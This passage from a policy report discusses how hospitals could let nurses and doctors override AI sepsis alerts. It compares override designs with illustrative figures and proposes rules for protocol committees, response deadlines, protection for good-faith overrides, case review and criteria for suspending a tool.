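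If an alert is purely advisory, Beebe can skip the test and Hart can call a doctor to choose a treatment, without getting permission or entering a reason in the software. That saves time, but a distracted or inexperienced nurse can ignore a correct warning just as easily, and managers learn nothing when she gives no reason. The clinician carries most of the blame because nobody required her to follow the alert.

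The earlier example of 1,000 alerts, of which 150 are correct, gives a rough idea of the staff time involved. Staff with discretion dismiss 7.5 of the correct alerts and 510 of the false ones. This estimate assumes that a call to a doctor takes five minutes, recording a reason takes one and screening a chart takes five. These times are invented, and the estimate also assumes, without evidence, that a remote nurse judges alerts as well as bedside staff do.

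| Design | Added delay to treatment | True alerts dismissed | Needless treatments | Extra staff time | Who is likely to bear most blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | None | 0 | 850 | None for disputes | The hospital |
| Doctor's approval | Length of the call | Up to 7.5 | 340 or more | 43 hours for doctors, and as much for nurses | The approving doctor |
| Recorded reason | A minute or so | 7.5 | 340 | 9 hours | The clinician who overrides |
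| Remote screening | Time to read the chart | 7.5 | 340 | 83 hours for remote nurses | Shared |
| Advisory only | None | 7.5 or more | 340 or fewer | None for disputes | The bedside clinician |

Requiring a doctor's approval should reduce the number of true alerts that staff dismiss, because the doctor will catch some mistakes. It will also increase the number of needless treatments, because some nurses will comply with the alert to avoid the call. The figures don't include the time spent on treatment, and 510 extra blood tests or infusions could easily take longer than the 43 hours of calls.

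Remote screening also makes the alerts that reach the bedside more credible. About 480 of the 1,000 get through, and 30% of those are correct, up from 15%. If bedside staff still dismiss alerts at the same rates, needless treatments fall to 136, but remote and bedside staff together dismiss about 15 true alerts. A hospital that adds remote screening should therefore watch more closely for missed cases.

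The two cases suggest that the rule for overriding a protocol should depend on the step the protocol requires. A recorded reason and a prompt recheck would be enough for most disputes over a blood test, unless infection is especially dangerous for the patient. A dispute over fluids needs a doctor at once, and the nurse should be able to hold the infusion until the doctor arrives.

### What professional bodies recommend

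National guidance deals more with choosing and monitoring software than with disagreements about its output. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance in September 2025. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training.

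Several of the guidance's seven elements would help with disputes. With local monitoring, a nurse would know how often the alert is right on her ward, and training could explain when she may override it. Confidential reporting could capture harm from following the software as well as from ignoring it. But none of the elements is a procedure for settling a disagreement at the bedside, and the guidance is voluntary. A hospital could adopt all seven and still discipline a nurse for an override that was reasonable when she made it.

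In a 2022 position statement, the American Nurses Association, a professional body, said that AI adds to nurses' knowledge and judgement rather than replacing them, and that nurses remain responsible for their practice when they use it. This gives nurses a professional reason to object to a bad recommendation, but little help if their employer insists on it. The same principle could also count against nurses who make a mistake by following the software.

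National Nurses United's bill of rights for nurses and patients includes a right to exercise professional judgement. The union also argues that hospitals should hire more nurses instead of using AI to make up for shortages. It does not reject AI entirely, according to Tech Policy Press, but its president, Cathy Kennedy, traces its suspicion to the arrival of electronic records at Kaiser in 2004, well before hospitals called their software AI. More nurses would make it easier to investigate alerts, but hospitals would still need a rule for handling disagreements.

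The American Hospital Association has supported keeping clinicians involved in decisions that algorithms inform, and has asked federal officials for rules flexible enough to suit hospitals of different sizes. Hospital groups are more wary of giving individual staff enforceable rights, as their campaign against California's AB 2575 showed. Management can therefore support human oversight while preferring to decide which staff carry it out.

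Clinical guidelines may offer more practical help than AI guidance. The 2021 international sepsis guidelines recommend giving antibiotics within an hour when a patient is in shock or very likely has sepsis. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they recommend a rapid investigation and suggest antibiotics within three hours if the concern remains. A protocol based on them would give a nurse with doubts some time to resolve them, so she would not have to choose immediately between full treatment and an override.

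### Proposed rules and management's objections

Clinicians who help write a protocol can include predictable exceptions in it. Federal rules already require medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders to approve a hospital's protocols, but those leaders may not have answered a sepsis alert for years. The proposal would give working nurses and doctors a fixed share of the seats on the committee that sets the threshold, wording and exclusions, with paid time to attend.

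In talks with the Alliance, Kaiser's managers raised the main objections, which concern feasibility, confidentiality and speed. These concerns are real, especially for a hospital buying dozens of products, but Kochan and colleagues argue that leaving workers out often causes the delays managers want to avoid. UCHealth's experience supports this argument, since its alerts achieved nothing for three months, until managers consulted the people who were supposed to act on them. Confidentiality is a weaker objection for a sepsis protocol than for a purchase, because the committee needs to know how the alert performs on the ward, not what the hospital paid for it.

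A time limit would keep disputes from dragging on. Hospital policy might require a doctor to respond within 15 minutes when a nurse challenges a protocol, and specify what happens if no one does. For example, a blood test could go ahead by default while a full infusion waits.

Managers can fairly object to a deadline because a small hospital may have only one doctor at night, who may be busy with a cardiac arrest, and a missed deadline creates a damaging record. But the doctor would be just as unavailable without a deadline, and the hospital could name a substitute in advance, such as a critical care doctor at a remote centre.

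The delay usually adds little risk. Based on the New York figures, waiting an extra 15 minutes would raise a sepsis patient's risk of death from 20% to about 20.16%. If only 15% of flagged patients have sepsis, that is about one additional death in 4,200 such delays. For hour-long delays, it would be about one in 1,050. These averages don't apply to someone with collapsing blood pressure, like Hart's patient, for whom the delay would have to be limited to a minute or two.

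Hospitals resist protection for good-faith overrides more than any other proposal because they fear it would also shield neglect, as they argued against AB 2575. A hospital policy or union contract could define good faith by the nurse's actions, so that no one would have to judge her motives. To be protected, she would have to examine the patient, record a reason, tell the responsible doctor and check the patient again within a set time.

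Under such a test, a nurse who skipped the examination would have no protection. If a nurse did all four things and was still wrong, the hospital could review the decision clinically but not suspend the nurse. Texas's safe harbour is a partial precedent, since it also protects only nurses who act in good faith and follow the procedure. For nurses who repeatedly make honest mistakes, the policy could let managers require retraining or supervision, which would protect patients without punishing the nurse for having disagreed.

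Reviewers could also look for cases in which a clinician followed the protocol despite having good reason to think it was wrong for the patient. Reviewing these cases would show nurses that compliance isn't automatically safe, and would give the committee evidence about exceptions missing from the protocol.

Quality departments would object to the work of reviewing these cases, but sampling would keep it manageable. Each month, reading 50 overrides and 50 cases in which clinicians followed the protocol would take 25 hours, at 15 minutes per case. Hospital lawyers would object to creating a record of needless treatments. Laws in many states keep properly conducted peer reviews out of malpractice cases, but they don't protect the facts in the patient's chart.

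However, a random sample of overrides is a poor way to find missed cases. In the ward with 1,000 alerts, only 7.5 of 517.5 dismissals were wrong, so a sample of 50 would have about an even chance of containing no wrong dismissals. Reviewers should therefore also check the records of patients later diagnosed with sepsis for dismissed alerts. A random sample of followed alerts is a much better way to find wrong compliance, because about 70% of the alerts that staff followed in that example were false. Reviewers would have to judge whether the clinician could have known at the time that the alert was false.

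The last proposal is that hospitals write a rule, before a tool goes into use, for when they will suspend or withdraw it. UC Davis and Penn's review board were both comparing a tool with something else when UC Davis dropped the BioButton sensor and the board stopped the trial of the near-hard stop. A hospital that has bought software, trained its staff and promised its board a fall in deaths may find it harder to admit that the alert isn't working.

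Managers object that a fixed rule could remove a useful alert after one bad month, or stop a project that only needs repair. For example, a strict rule might have ended UCHealth's pilot programme before its redesign. To meet this objection, the rule could trigger a pause and a review, with withdrawal only if the repaired version also fails.

The measurement period also matters. If an alert flags 100 patients a month and 15% of its alerts are correct in the long run, the monthly figure will often vary by chance between 8% and 22%. Over three months, the range narrows to about 11% to 19%. A rule that suspended the alert below 10% would be much less likely to suspend it by chance if it used three months of data, but it would also keep a failing tool in use longer. To reduce that risk, a hospital could also suspend the alert immediately after any serious injury that reviewers trace to it.
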